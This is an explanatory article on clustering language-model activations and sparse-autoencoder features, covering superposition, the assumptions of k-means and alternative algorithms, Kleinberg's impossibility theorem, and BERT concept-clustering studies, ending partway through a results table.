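# Clustering neural network activations and features: what the methods assume and where they fail

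## Activations, features and what gets clustered

Cluster analysis sorts objects into groups whose members resemble each other more than they resemble anything outside the group. Interpretability researchers apply it to activations, the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output. They collect activations for many inputs, run a clustering algorithm, look at what the members of each group have in common, and treat the groups as concepts that the network has learned. How sound that last step is depends on how well the learned representations fit the algorithm's assumptions about the shape, size and separation of groups.

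A neural network transforms its input in a sequence of layers. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then computes a list of d numbers for every token at every layer. This list is called an activation, and it can be pictured as a point in d-dimensional space. BERT, an early language model, has twelve layers and d = 768 in its standard version, so a text of 1,000 tokens yields 12,000 points. In transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, researchers usually take activations from the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the residual stream at one layer as a matrix with d rows and one column per token in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Because layers mix information between positions, each column depends on the token's context, so "bank" in a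 sentence about rivers and "bank" in a sentence about loans correspond to different points.

Single entries of the activation vector make poor units of analysis. Where a layer's design singles out particular coordinates, researchers call them neurons, and a neuron in a language model often responds strongly to several unrelated things. The usual unit is therefore the feature, a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this word names a city". No definition of a feature is fully satisfactory. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers counting any function of the input as a feature, or only properties that people can understand. It settles on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and concedes that this is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues propose a more testable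 definition, in which a structure in activation space is a feature only if its activity predicts a concept and also causally affects how the model expresses that concept. By that definition, a cluster of activations is at best a candidate feature until both conditions have been shown to hold.

Most work models a feature as a direction. The activation x is then a weighted sum,

x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

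where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is the strength with which it is present. A French sentence about a dog has some amount of the French direction in it and some amount of the dog direction. This is the linear representation hypothesis. It does well for many features, though some seem to occupy a curve or a surface (a manifold) instead of a single line.

A space of d dimensions can hold at most d directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks represented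 all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

Features interfere with one another when their directions are not orthogonal. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, and the cosine of 72° is 0.31. If a feature is measured by projecting the activation onto its direction, a feature present at strength 1 reads as 1 when it is alone and 1.31 when a neighbour is also present at strength 1. When only the neighbour is present, the absent feature still reads as 0.31. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe a worse case, with three features placed 120° apart in a plane. If all three fire equally, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as if none had fired. No decoder or clustering algorithm can tell those two inputs apart from the activation. It is uncertain how much of this carries over from toy networks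 to large ones, as Elhage and colleagues said of their own results.

If features overlap in this way, someone has to pull them apart again. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that takes an activation x and rebuilds it from a few entries of a large learned dictionary:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)  and  x̂ = b + f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + fₘ(x)vₘ

The formula on the left is the encoder, which computes how strongly dictionary entry i fires on x. The formula on the right is the decoder, which adds up one vector per active entry to give the reconstruction x̂. The vector vᵢ is the decoder direction of entry i. Training adjusts eᵢ, cᵢ, b and vᵢ to reduce the squared distance between x and x̂, with a penalty or a hard limit that keeps most fᵢ at zero for any one token. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1, 4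 and 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65% of the entries never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

Papers commonly call the dictionary entries "features" as well, but the entries are estimates of features, and the quality of those estimates has to be assessed separately.

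### Three kinds of data

A researcher with an SAE can cluster inputs by their activations, features by when they fire, or feature directions by their coordinates. An artificial example fits all of this in one small matrix. It has two dimensions, three features (French text, legal text and computer code), and four words, two from a French contract and two from a program.

| | French fires | legal fires | code fires | coordinate 1 | coordinate 2 |
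|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| contract, word 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| contract, word 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| program, word 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| program, word 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| French alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| legal alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| code alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The first four rows are words, and their two coordinates are their activations. Each of the last three rows is an imaginary input on which only one feature fires, at strength 1, so its coordinates are that feature's direction.

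*Inputs, described by their activations*, are the four word rows, with their activations in the coordinate columns. The first contract word lies 0.45 from the first program word and 1.41 from the other contract word. Choosing the two groups with the smallest squared distances to their means puts the two weakly firing words in one group and the two strongly firing words in the other, so each group contains one word of French law and one of computer code.

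*Features, described by when they fire*, are the three firing columns, with one value per word. The French and legal features have the same column (1, 2, 0, 0), so they form a group that excludes the code feature. Neurons can be clustered the same way, since a neuron also has one value per token.

*Feature directions, described by their coordinates*, are the bottom three rows under the coordinate columns. French and legal have a cosine of 0, and legal and code have a cosine of 0.8, so this time legal and code cluster together and French is on its own.

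The legal feature can therefore be grouped with French or with code, depending on the description used, and both groupings are valid. Having only two dimensions forces this crowding, whereas real activation spaces often have thousands. But even there, features that fire together need not point the same way, so researchers have to decide which kind of similarity their question concerns. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that it clusters decoder directions rather than token activations because the directions show which dictionary entries write into similar parts of the residual stream.

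### The usual pipeline

Whatever the data, the work tends to follow the same steps: choosing a layer and a set of tokens, preprocessing the vectors, choosing a distance, clustering, naming the clusters and using them. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) covers nearly all of these steps and shows how many decisions they involve.

They clustered the activations of each BERT layer separately, though they could afford human labels only for the last one. (Researchers usually choose a layer partly by cost and partly by hunch. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of their model partly because they expected abstract features there.) They drew about five million tokens from 250,000 sentences of news text, then cut them to about 210,000 tokens by removing words that occurred only once or more than ten times, along with closed-class words such as "the"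 and "of". Memory was a main reason for the cut, since their algorithm needs about 400 gigabytes for 200,000 vectors. The cut also means that the results could not show any structure BERT has for common words.

This study preprocessed its activations only lightly, averaging the vectors of the pieces when BERT split a word into several. Heavier preprocessing can change the results a great deal. In some models, a few enormous activation values put up to 99.9% of all variance along a single direction, the first principal component. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) removed that component before training SAEs and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. With this change, two training runs on the same affected model shared between 73% and 99.5% of their 50 most important features, compared with between 4% and 39.5% without it.

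Dalvi and colleagues used squared Euclidean distance and a hierarchical algorithm that merges the closest groups step by step. They also had to choose the number of clusters. Two standard aids for choosing it gave unreliable results, so they settled on 1,000 by trial, aiming to avoid having many clusters with more than 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five distinct words. This is a sensible way to get groups a person can read, but because they chose 1,000 for readability, it is not evidence of how many concepts BERT has.

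To name the clusters, three annotators looked at 279 of them, along with the sentences the words came from, and judged 243 (87%) meaningful. One cluster held decimal numbers used as percentages, and its nearest neighbour held decimal numbers used for sums of money. The researchers also checked how far BERT's groupings follow textbook grammar, and found that 30% of the 1,000 clusters matched a part-of-speech tag. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) uses the same clustering procedure to explain individual predictions.

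### Compression and discovery

What a clustering has to achieve depends on its purpose. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, distinguishes "constructive" aims, where someone splits up data for practical reasons, from "realist" aims, where the groups should correspond to meaningful real structure. *Onset of a conceptual outline map* (2023) makes much the same distinction between constructing groups and finding them, and lists data compression as an example of constructing them.

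Compression requires only a small error, which clustering can achieve even when the data contain no groups. For example, points spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 have a variance of 1/12. If we cut the line into ten equal pieces and replace every point with the middle of its piece, the mean squared error is 1/1200, so the ten "clusters" explain 99% of the variance.

To claim a discovery is to claim that the groups exist in the representation and that something other than the algorithm's own cuts separates them. Most failures of clustering in interpretability come from reading a compression result as a discovery. This mistake is easy to make because the same procedure often serves both aims. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026), for example, applies a compression technique called vector quantisation to language model activations. An encoder maps each activation into a new space, where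 it is replaced by the nearest vector in a learned codebook, and a decoder reconstructs the original activation from that vector. Tokens that share a codebook vector are treated as a latent concept. Good reconstruction would show that the codebook is an efficient summary, but showing that its entries are the model's concepts would require other evidence.

SAEs have the same problem, which has been measured on data where the true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and tested four types of SAE with dictionaries of exactly the right size. When some features were common and others rare, as in practice, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost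 all of them frequent ones, and the best recovered 43%. Explained variance can mislead even when it is close to 100%. Delisle and Tan report a dictionary that explained 99.96% of the variance but missed a third of the variance outside the first principal component. This is possible because when one direction carries 99.9% of the variance, everything else in the activations accounts for only 0.1%.

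Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models while holding some of the SAEs' components at or near their random starting values. These SAEs learned far less than ordinary ones but scored almost as well on an automated test of interpretability, 0.87 against 0.90. An annotator who finds a theme in 87% of clusters has therefore shown that the clusters are readable, which is useful, but readability doesn't establish how much the method has learned.

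Shi and colleagues separate claims about a feature into levels. One level is that the feature's value can be read from the activation, a higher one is that its true direction has been identified, and a still higher one is that intervening on it changes behaviour through the expected pathway. Evidence for one level does not automatically support the next. Claims about clusters can be graded in the same way. For example, an activation being near a particular centroid (the mean of a cluster) may predict something about the input even if the cluster's boundary is arbitrary.

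Failure to find clusters also doesn't show that a distinction is absent. Hennig points out that the distinction between men and women is real, yet it may not appear in the answers to an attitude survey. Likewise, a network could represent singular and plural by a slight shift along one direction, with no gap between the two sets of nouns. Whether a method detects such structure depends on what the method assumes. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows this for SAEs. The encoder given above can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from the others, while a variant that keeps a fixed number of active entries requires concepts to differ by angle and to have equal dimensionality. Each encoder misses concepts that are arranged differently, and the reconstruction error may not reveal this.

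## What the standard clustering algorithms assume

k-means is probably the most widely used clustering method, and the other standard methods are easiest to understand by how they differ from it. The user chooses a number of clusters, k, and the method looks for the division of the points into k clusters with the smallest

J = Σ_c Σ_{x in c} ‖x − μ_c‖²

Here μ_c is the centroid of cluster c, so J adds up the squared distance from every point to the centroid of its own cluster. Nobody can check every possible division, since there are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to split even 100 points in two. The usual procedure, Lloyd's algorithm, starts from k provisional centroids and alternates between two steps:

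1. Assignment: put each point in the cluster with the nearest centroid.
2. Update: move each centroid to the mean of the points now in its cluster.

With k = 2 and starting centroids at 0 and 2, k-means first splits the numbers 0, 2, 3 and 10 into {0} and {2, 3, 10}, then moves the centroids to 0 and 5. Now 2 is closer to 0 than to 5, so the clusters become {0, 2} and {3, 10}, with centroids 1 and 6.5. The third round moves 3 into the first cluster, and the algorithm stops at {0, 2, 3} and {10}. J is 38 after the first round, 26.5 after the second and 4.7 after the third.

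Neither step can raise J, because a point changes cluster only when another centroid is closer, and the mean of a set of points minimizes the total squared distance to them. The algorithm therefore always stops, but sometimes at a division that small changes can't improve even though a very different division would have a lower J. So people usually run it several times from random starting centroids and keep the result with the lowest J.

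### k-means as a simplified Gaussian mixture

The formula for J doesn't mention the shape or width of a group. The assumptions become visible when k-means is derived from a Gaussian mixture, a model in which each group is a Gaussian cloud with its own mean μ_c, covariance Σ_c and share of the data π_c:

p(x) = π₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_k N(x; μ_k, Σ_k)

The standard way to fit this model is expectation-maximisation (EM), which also alternates between two steps. The E-step computes each group's responsibility for each point, which is the probability that the point came from that group given the current parameters. The M-step re-estimates every share, mean and covariance, weighting each point by its responsibilities.

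Taking logarithms shows what decides the most probable group for a point x. It is the group with the lowest value of

(x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (x − μ_c) + log det Σ_c − 2 log π_c

The quadratic term is a squared distance measured in units of the group's spread, so a step along the group's long direction counts for less than a step of the same length across it. The determinant term penalises wide groups, and the share term favours groups with a larger share of the points. Three simplifications turn this rule into the assignment step of k-means.

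- *Give every group the same covariance.* The determinant term is then equal for all groups and drops out. This adds the assumption that the groups have the same width, shape and orientation.
- *Make that covariance spherical*, with variance σ² in every direction. The quadratic term becomes ‖x − μ_c‖²/σ², which is ordinary squared distance up to a constant. This adds the assumption that the groups are round.
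- *Let σ² shrink towards zero.* Multiplying the remaining expression by σ² gives ‖x − μ_c‖² − 2σ² log π_c, in which the share term vanishes. The nearest centroid gets a responsibility of 1 and all the others get 0, so each point belongs wholly to one cluster.

A small calculation illustrates the last step. Suppose a point has squared distance 4 from centroid A and 5 from centroid B, and the groups have equal shares of the data. Group A's responsibility for the point is 62% at σ² = 1 and 99.3% at σ² = 0.1. If B instead holds 90% of the data, B's responsibility is 85% at σ² = 1, but A's is 94% at σ² = 0.1. At the smaller variance, the group shares barely affect the assignment, which is one source of k-means' bias towards clusters of equal size.

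Kulis and Jordan (2011), in *Revisiting k-means*, give this derivation for the two steps of the algorithm, and Huggins and Saeedi (2015), in *Detailed Derivations of Small-Variance Asymptotics for some Hierarchical Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, state the corresponding limit for the objective J. K-means can also suit wider groups, although the limit shrinks their width towards zero. If σ² is fixed at any value, all groups have equal shares and every point is assigned outright to one group, the negative log-likelihood is J/(2σ²) plus a constant, so the division with the lowest J is also the most likely one. According to *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (2026), Lücke and Forster found a way in 2019 to derive Lloyd's algorithm without a limit, also starting from a mixture of spherical Gaussians.

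The mixture model also assumes that every point comes from exactly one group. A responsibility of 50% for each of two groups therefore means that the two are equally likely to have produced the point, not that the point belongs to both. A word that is both French and legal does not fit this assumption, whatever its responsibilities are.

### Two elongated groups

k-means runs on any table of numbers and always returns k clusters, so a violated assumption produces no error message. Roth, in *Demonstration of k-means assumptions*, an example page for the software library scikit-learn, runs it on stretched groups and on groups of unequal width, and gets tidy but wrong clusters each time.

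In a simple example, two Gaussian clouds contain equal numbers of points and are centred at (0, 3) and (0, −3). Each has standard deviation 10 along x and 1 along y, so they look like two long parallel bands. The horizontal line y = 0 puts 99.9% of the points on the correct side.

With the true partition, each cluster has variance 100 along x and 1 along y, or 101 per point. A vertical cut at x = 0 instead puts half of each band in each cluster. Cutting a Gaussian at its mean leaves each half with a fraction 1 − 2/π of the original variance, so the variance along x falls from 100 to 36.3. Along y, each cluster now mixes both bands and has variance 1 + 9 = 10. The total is 46.3, less than half the value for the true partition. The vertical cut is therefore much better by the k-means objective, although it carries no information about which band a point came from.

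More computation does not help here. With many points, Lloyd's algorithm can also stop at the true partition, but only if the run starts very close to it. If the first boundary passes through the middle of the data and is tilted more than about four degrees from the true one, each round tilts it further until it is vertical. Even if one of several runs ended at the true partition, the usual practice of keeping the run with the lowest J would discard it.

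The same calculation gives a general rule. Let the groups have shares p and 1 − p, let their centres be a distance D apart, and let both have variance V along some direction perpendicular to the line between the centres. Splitting the data correctly removes the variance between the centres, which is p(1 − p)D². Cutting both groups in half along the perpendicular direction removes (2/π)V, if the groups are Gaussian in that direction and the position along it is unrelated to group membership. The wrong cut therefore wins whenever

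p(1 − p)D² < (2/π)V

In the example, the two sides of the inequality are 9 and 63.7. The bands would have to be 16 apart, or 16 times their thickness, for the true partition to have the lower J. If one band held only 10% of the points, the distance would have to be nearly 27. If the points were spread evenly along the bands, the bands would have to be slightly farther apart, because a cut through the middle of a uniform distribution removes three quarters of its variance. When the inequality holds, the k-means optimum is certainly wrong. When it fails, the true partition has a lower J than this cut, but another partition could have a lower J still.

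Raising k changes the kind of error. With k = 4, four slices across both bands give a lower variance (about 21.7 per point) than halving each band separately (37.3), so the clusters still mix the groups. With k = 8, cutting each band into four pieces gives a lower variance (12.7) than eight slices across both bands (13.5). Each cluster is then nearly pure, but each real group is split into four. A clustering with very many clusters, such as the 1,000 that Dalvi and colleagues used for BERT, is therefore less likely to merge distinct groups and more likely to split single ones.

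Experiments on artificial data match the arithmetic. In *What to Do When K-Means Clustering Fails*, Raykov, Boukouvalas and colleagues (2016) generated two-dimensional datasets of 4,000 points, each with three groups. They scored the results by normalised mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect match with the true groups and 0 for no relation. On elongated groups of equal size, one of them rotated relative to the others, k-means scored 0.56 and a Gaussian mixture 0.93. A hundred random restarts did not improve k-means, and even when started from the true assignments, it moved to the same poor solution. On round groups of different widths, k-means scored 0.57 and the mixture 0.89. The comparison somewhat favours the mixture, since its EM runs began at the true parameters, but a better start would not have fixed the k-means results.

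These problems disappear when the groups are far enough apart. On another of the datasets, the groups differed in shape, width and number of points but lay far apart, and k-means scored 1.00. For round groups, *The Informativeness of K-Means for Learning Mixture Models* (2017) proves that, with enough separation and enough data, every optimal k-means clustering is close to the true one with high probability. The separation has to be larger when some groups are rare. So k-means can be trusted on groups that are obvious anyway, but a researcher clustering activations is usually trying to find out whether such groups exist.

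### What the alternatives relax

**Full-covariance Gaussian mixtures** drop the simplifications above. Each group has its own covariance, so it can be an ellipse of any width and orientation, and assignments take into account each group's share of the data. In the two-band example, the point (15, 3) is 15 units from the centre of its own band. When distances are scaled by each band's spread, its squared distance is 15²/10² = 2.25 to its own band and 38.25 to the other, so the mixture assigns it to the correct band with near certainty.

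A Gaussian mixture with unrestricted covariances has many quantities to estimate. A covariance matrix in d dimensions has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, which for BERT's 768 dimensions is 295,296 per group. Dalvi and colleagues had about 210 activations per cluster on average. A covariance estimated from 210 points in 768 dimensions is zero in most directions and has no inverse, so the quadratic term cannot be computed. Practical versions restrict the covariances. Mixtures of factor analyzers, for instance, allow each group a few long directions plus noise. The likelihood can also grow without limit as one group shrinks onto a single point, so software usually sets a minimum variance. The method still assumes that the groups are Gaussian. When Raykov and colleagues added four outliers to three round groups, the mixture scored 0.65, no better than k-means at 0.67.

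**Ward's method** builds a tree. It begins with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the pair whose merger raises J the least. For clusters A and B with n_A and n_B points, the increase is

n_A n_B / (n_A + n_B) × ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

The user no longer has to fix k in advance, because cutting the tree at different heights gives different numbers of clusters. There are also no random starts. But the objective is still J, so the method still favours round clusters, and it cannot undo an early merger. Suppose the clusters in the two-band example have grown to 50 points each. Merging two pieces that face each other across the gap, with centroids 6 apart, raises J by 25 × 36 = 900. Merging two neighbouring pieces of the same band, with centroids 8 apart, raises it by 25 × 64 = 1,600. The method therefore joins the bands to each other before it has assembled either of them.

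Ward's method belongs to a family of tree-building methods that differ only in how they measure the distance between clusters. Single linkage, another member of the family, uses the distance between the two closest points in different clusters. It doesn't use centroids, so it places no restriction on a cluster's shape. *A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering* (Zadeh and Ben-David, 2012) explains that single linkage groups points according to whether a path of short hops connects them, however far apart they are. This suits long and curved groups, but a few stray points in the gap between two large groups can cause them to merge.

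**DBSCAN** deals with the bridges by requiring clusters to be dense. The user sets a radius ε and a count m. A point is a core point if at least m points lie within ε of it. Core points within ε of each other join the same cluster, a non-core point within ε of a core point joins that point's cluster, and everything else counts as noise. DBSCAN assumes that a single density threshold fits the whole dataset, so that every group is denser than the threshold and every gap is sparser. It makes no assumption about shape and finds the number of clusters itself.

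The two bands satisfy this easily. The density between them never exceeds about 2% of the density at their centres, so a threshold at 5% separates them and leaves at most about 5% of the points as noise. A single threshold can fail when groups differ in density. If a third group were a hundred times sparser than the bands, the 5% threshold would discard all of it, and any threshold low enough to keep it would merge the bands.

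**HDBSCAN** removes the single threshold. It first replaces the distance between two points with the largest of their actual distance and each point's distance to its m-th nearest neighbour, which lengthens distances in sparse regions. It then applies single linkage to the new distances, which amounts to running DBSCAN at every threshold. It ignores splits that produce fewer points than a minimum cluster size, and from the remaining tree it usually selects the clusters that persist over the widest range of thresholds. Groups can now have different densities, but there must still be a sparser region between them. Two equal Gaussian groups on a line with standard deviation 1 have such a region only if their centres are more than 2 apart. A Gaussian mixture can in principle separate closer groups because it assumes a shape for each group, but DBSCAN and HDBSCAN treat them as one.

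**Spectral clustering** replaces the points with a graph. It links points that are near each other, with a weight w_ij that falls as the distance grows, and then looks for groups with few links between them. To do so it gives each point i a number f_i and makes

½ Σ_ij w_ij (f_i − f_j)²

as small as possible without making all the numbers equal. Strongly linked points then get similar numbers. Several such sets of numbers, each at right angles to the others, give every point a new set of coordinates, and k-means finds the clusters there. If the graph fell into k completely separate parts, all points in a part would land on the same spot and k-means could hardly fail. The original groups can therefore be long or curved. In the two-band example, a thin strip along the true boundary contains only a ninth as many points as an equally thin strip along the vertical cut, so far fewer links cross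 the true boundary.

Spectral clustering assumes that the graph correctly represents which points are similar. If the weights fall too slowly with distance, separate groups merge, and if they fall too fast, a single group splits. The user must choose that scale as well as k. To avoid splitting off single points, common versions also divide the total weight of the cut edges by the sizes of the clusters, which favours clusters of similar size.

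**Subspace clustering** assumes that each group lies near its own line, plane or other low-dimensional subspace, so two groups can share a centre and differ only in direction. One version writes each point as a weighted sum of the other points, choosing the weights whose absolute values have the smallest total. Each sum tends to involve points from the same subspace, and spectral clustering then uses the weights as links between points.

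Subspace clustering separates the four words from the French contract and the computer program by document, whereas the k-means objective groups them by strength. The activation of the second contract word is exactly twice that of the first, and the same holds for the two program words, so each pair lies on its own line through the origin. The method works here only because the French and legal features always fire in the same proportion. If the proportion varied, the contract words would fill a plane, and in two dimensions that plane would also contain the program words. The basic version of the method fails on the two elongated bands because neither lies along a line through the origin.

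Some methods remove only the need to choose k. Kulis and Jordan derive one that opens a new cluster whenever a point's squared distance to every centroid exceeds a limit λ, which is equivalent to minimising J + λk. The user has to choose λ instead, and the method still assumes round clusters.

| Method | Shape of a group | Size of a group | Overlap | What the user sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | round, all equally wide | works best when similar | none, one cluster per point | k |
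| Full-covariance mixture | ellipse, each with its own width and orientation | any share, but enough points to estimate a covariance | clouds may run into each other; each point still has one source | k, floor under the variances |
| Ward's method | as for k-means | as for k-means | none, but clusters are nested | height at which to cut the tree |
| DBSCAN | any connected shape | any, but all above one density | none; needs a sparse gap; leaves out noise | ε and m |
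| HDBSCAN | any connected shape | at least the minimum; densities may differ | none; needs a sparser gap; leaves out noise | minimum cluster size, m |
| Spectral clustering | any shape that the graph connects well | common versions favour similar sizes | none; needs few links between groups | k, rule and scale for the links |
| Subspace clustering | flat through the origin, of low dimension | enough points to span the flat | flats may cross; each point still lies on one | number of clusters, penalty on the weights |

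All seven methods in the table put a point in at most one group at any one level of detail. Switching between these methods does not remove that assumption for data in which several features are active at once.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Since every method gives something up, it is natural to ask whether a better one could avoid the trade-offs. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved a limit on what such a method could do. He treated a clustering method as a function that takes the distances between all pairs of points and returns a partition, and considered three properties:

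- *Scale invariance*: multiplying all distances by the same positive number leaves the partition unchanged.
- *Richness*: every possible partition of the points is the output for some set of distances.
- *Consistency*: if distances within clusters shrink or stay the same, and distances between clusters grow or stay the same, the partition does not change.

No function has all three properties. If one did, then by richness it would put all the points in one cluster for some set of distances A, and each point in its own cluster for another set B. Suppose B is scaled down until every distance is smaller than the corresponding distance in A. By scale invariance, each point is still in its own cluster. But shrinking the distances inside A's single cluster can also produce the scaled B, so by consistency all the points must be in one cluster, which is a contradiction. The theorem does not depend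 on these extreme partitions, because Kleinberg proved that a scale-invariant and consistent method can never return both a partition and a finer version of it.

Single linkage can satisfy any two of the three properties, depending on its stopping rule. It violates richness if it stops at a fixed number of clusters, scale invariance if it stops at a fixed distance, and consistency if it stops at a fixed fraction of the largest distance.

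The theorem rules out any method that determines both the clusters and their number from the distances while satisfying all three properties. It does not show that clustering is meaningless, or that the groups in a particular dataset are arbitrary. How much the result matters depends on whether all three properties are desirable, and consistency is the doubtful one. Shrinking the distances within a cluster can leave its members in two tight groups. A sensible method would then split them into two clusters, but a consistent method must keep them as one.

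Most replies relax this requirement or change the problem slightly. Zadeh and Ben-David give the method k as an input and require only that it can produce every partition into k clusters. The requirements are then compatible, since single linkage meets all of them. Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, apply the axioms to a score for partitions instead of to the method that finds them. Shrinking distances within clusters and increasing distances between them must then not lower the existing partition's score, though another partition may now score higher. One score that satisfies all the axioms compares each point's distance to its nearest cluster representative with its distance to the second nearest.

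These replies do more for clustering in general than for k-means. *Clustering Redemption* (Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn, 2018) shows that k-means violates consistency even on data with very clear clusters. It proposes a weaker axiom, which requires the partition to stay the same only if the best number of clusters does. Single linkage satisfies this axiom on all data, but the paper proves it for k-means only when the largest cluster has at most 1.5 times as many points as the smallest and every point is more than 5.3 times as far from any other centre as from its own. The point (15, 3) in the two-band example is 15 from its own centre and 16.2 from the other, a ratio of 1.08. Even round groups rarely qualify in high dimensions. In 768 dimensions, a typical point of a round Gaussian group lies about 28 standard deviations from its own centre, so the centres would have to be about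 144 standard deviations apart. k-means often succeeds with much smaller gaps, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. *Wide Gaps and Clustering Axioms* (2023) presents a version of k-means that satisfies all three original axioms, again for data with gaps between clusters that the paper describes as very large.

Returning a tree instead of a single partition also removes the conflict, since a tree can contain both a cluster and its two knots. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, translate the three properties to trees, add the requirement that the labels of the points make no difference, and prove that infinitely many methods satisfy all four properties. One is a form of single linkage that can merge more than two clusters at once, but the corresponding form of Ward's method does not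 satisfy all four. No method that does finds all the clusters that the others find, and many of these methods contradict one another. However, sufficiently well-separated clusters appear in the tree of every method that satisfies the four properties. Whether less separated groups appear depends on which method the researcher picks.

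## Grouping inputs by their activations

Most studies that look for concepts by clustering activations use one vector per word or image. (Researchers also cluster activations to detect poisoned training data, cluster contrast pairs, which differ only in whether a claim is presented as true or false, and replace k-means with mixtures of factor analyzers.)

The BERT study by Dalvi and colleagues became a template for work on language models. Its annotators found 87% of the sampled clusters meaningful and agreed with each other fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they counted a cluster as meaningful if its words had any lexical, grammatical or semantic relation, so a cluster of superlatives ending in "-est" qualified, as did a cluster of places in Germany. The 279 clusters received 174 different labels, of which 152 were semantic.

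The annotators also looked at 187 clusters together with their siblings, the clusters that Ward's method would merge them with next. In 142 cases (76%), the merged cluster was also meaningful. For example, rock bands from the US and rock bands from the UK are sensible as separate groups or as a single group of rock bands. So the annotators would have accepted many values of K below 1,000, and a researcher can't use the share of meaningful clusters to determine which value is right.

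The word filter removed every word that occurred more than ten times, so an average cluster of about 210 tokens had to contain at least 21 different words. Without the filter, a common word could have filled a cluster by itself, and annotators would have seen many more clusters that only grouped occurrences of the same word.

The kinds of categories that clusters matched also depended on the layer. To compare layers without more human labels, Dalvi and colleagues counted a cluster as matching a known category if at least 90% of its tokens belonged to it. Clusters of words that share a string of letters were most common before the first layer and became rarer in later layers. Parts of speech and other grammatical categories appeared mainly in the middle and upper layers, while categories from WordNet, a dictionary database organised by meaning, matched best in the lower layers. These figures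 depend on how fine the categories are. Merging the part-of-speech tags into nine coarse ones raised the share of last-layer clusters that matched a tag from 30% to 50%.

Even a readable cluster can be hard to interpret. One BERT cluster contained "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" along with "Maid", "Nanny" and "housekeeper", and it included the word "housekeeping" from a headline about a welfare office. Dalvi and colleagues took this as a sign that BERT associates such work with women. That may be correct, but the words also share the topic of home and family, and we cannot tell from the cluster alone which property grouped them. Knowing where BERT puts "butler" and "dad" would help distinguish the two explanations.

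### Irregular clusters

Dalvi and colleagues later assigned new tokens to their clusters. They first assigned each token to the nearest centroid, but this was inaccurate, which they attributed to the clusters' irregular, non-spherical shapes. A logistic regression classifier did better, with a precision of 75% on held-out data. They kept only its most confident assignments, which gave them labels for nearly a million tokens.

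The failure of centroid assignment reflects some mixture of BERT's geometry and the order of the mergers, so it does not by itself show that BERT's concepts have irregular shapes. Ward's method can produce the same failure on data with no interesting shape, because it never undoes a merger. Suppose two points lie at 0, one at 4, one at 6 and ten at 9. The method first joins 4 and 6. Joining that pair to the points at 0 would then raise the k-means objective by 25, and joining it to the points at 9 would raise it by 26.7, so the method joins it to the points at 0. The final clusters have centroids at 2.5 and 9, and the point at 6 is closer to the other cluster's centroid than to its own.

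A comparison of algorithms on data with known answers gives better evidence about shape. In *To Word Senses and Beyond*, Liétard, Denis and Keller (2024) used SemCor, a collection of texts in which annotators marked each word with its WordNet concept. Words that share a concept are synonyms in that sense, as "test" and "trial" can be. The data had 1,560 nouns with at least ten marked occurrences each, about 53,000 occurrences in all, and 3,855 concepts. To get a vector for each occurrence, the researchers averaged over layers 14 to 17 of BERT Large's 24 layers, because these layers gave the best scores on a sample of the concepts.

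They compared k-means with an agglomerative method that merges the clusters with the smallest average distance between members and stops at a distance threshold. They ran each method on every noun separately, on all nouns together, and in two stages. The two-stage version clusters the occurrences of each noun, then clusters the averages of those clusters across nouns. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect match. The first two columns show how well the groups of nouns match WordNet's concepts, taking into account how many clusters each noun belongs to. The third shows how well the methods divide the occurrences of single nouns into senses.

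| | All concepts | Concepts with several nouns | Senses of single nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster per noun | 0.61 | 0.50 | – |
| k-means, each noun separately | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Agglomerative, each noun separately | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| k-means, all nouns together | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Agglomerative, all nouns together | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
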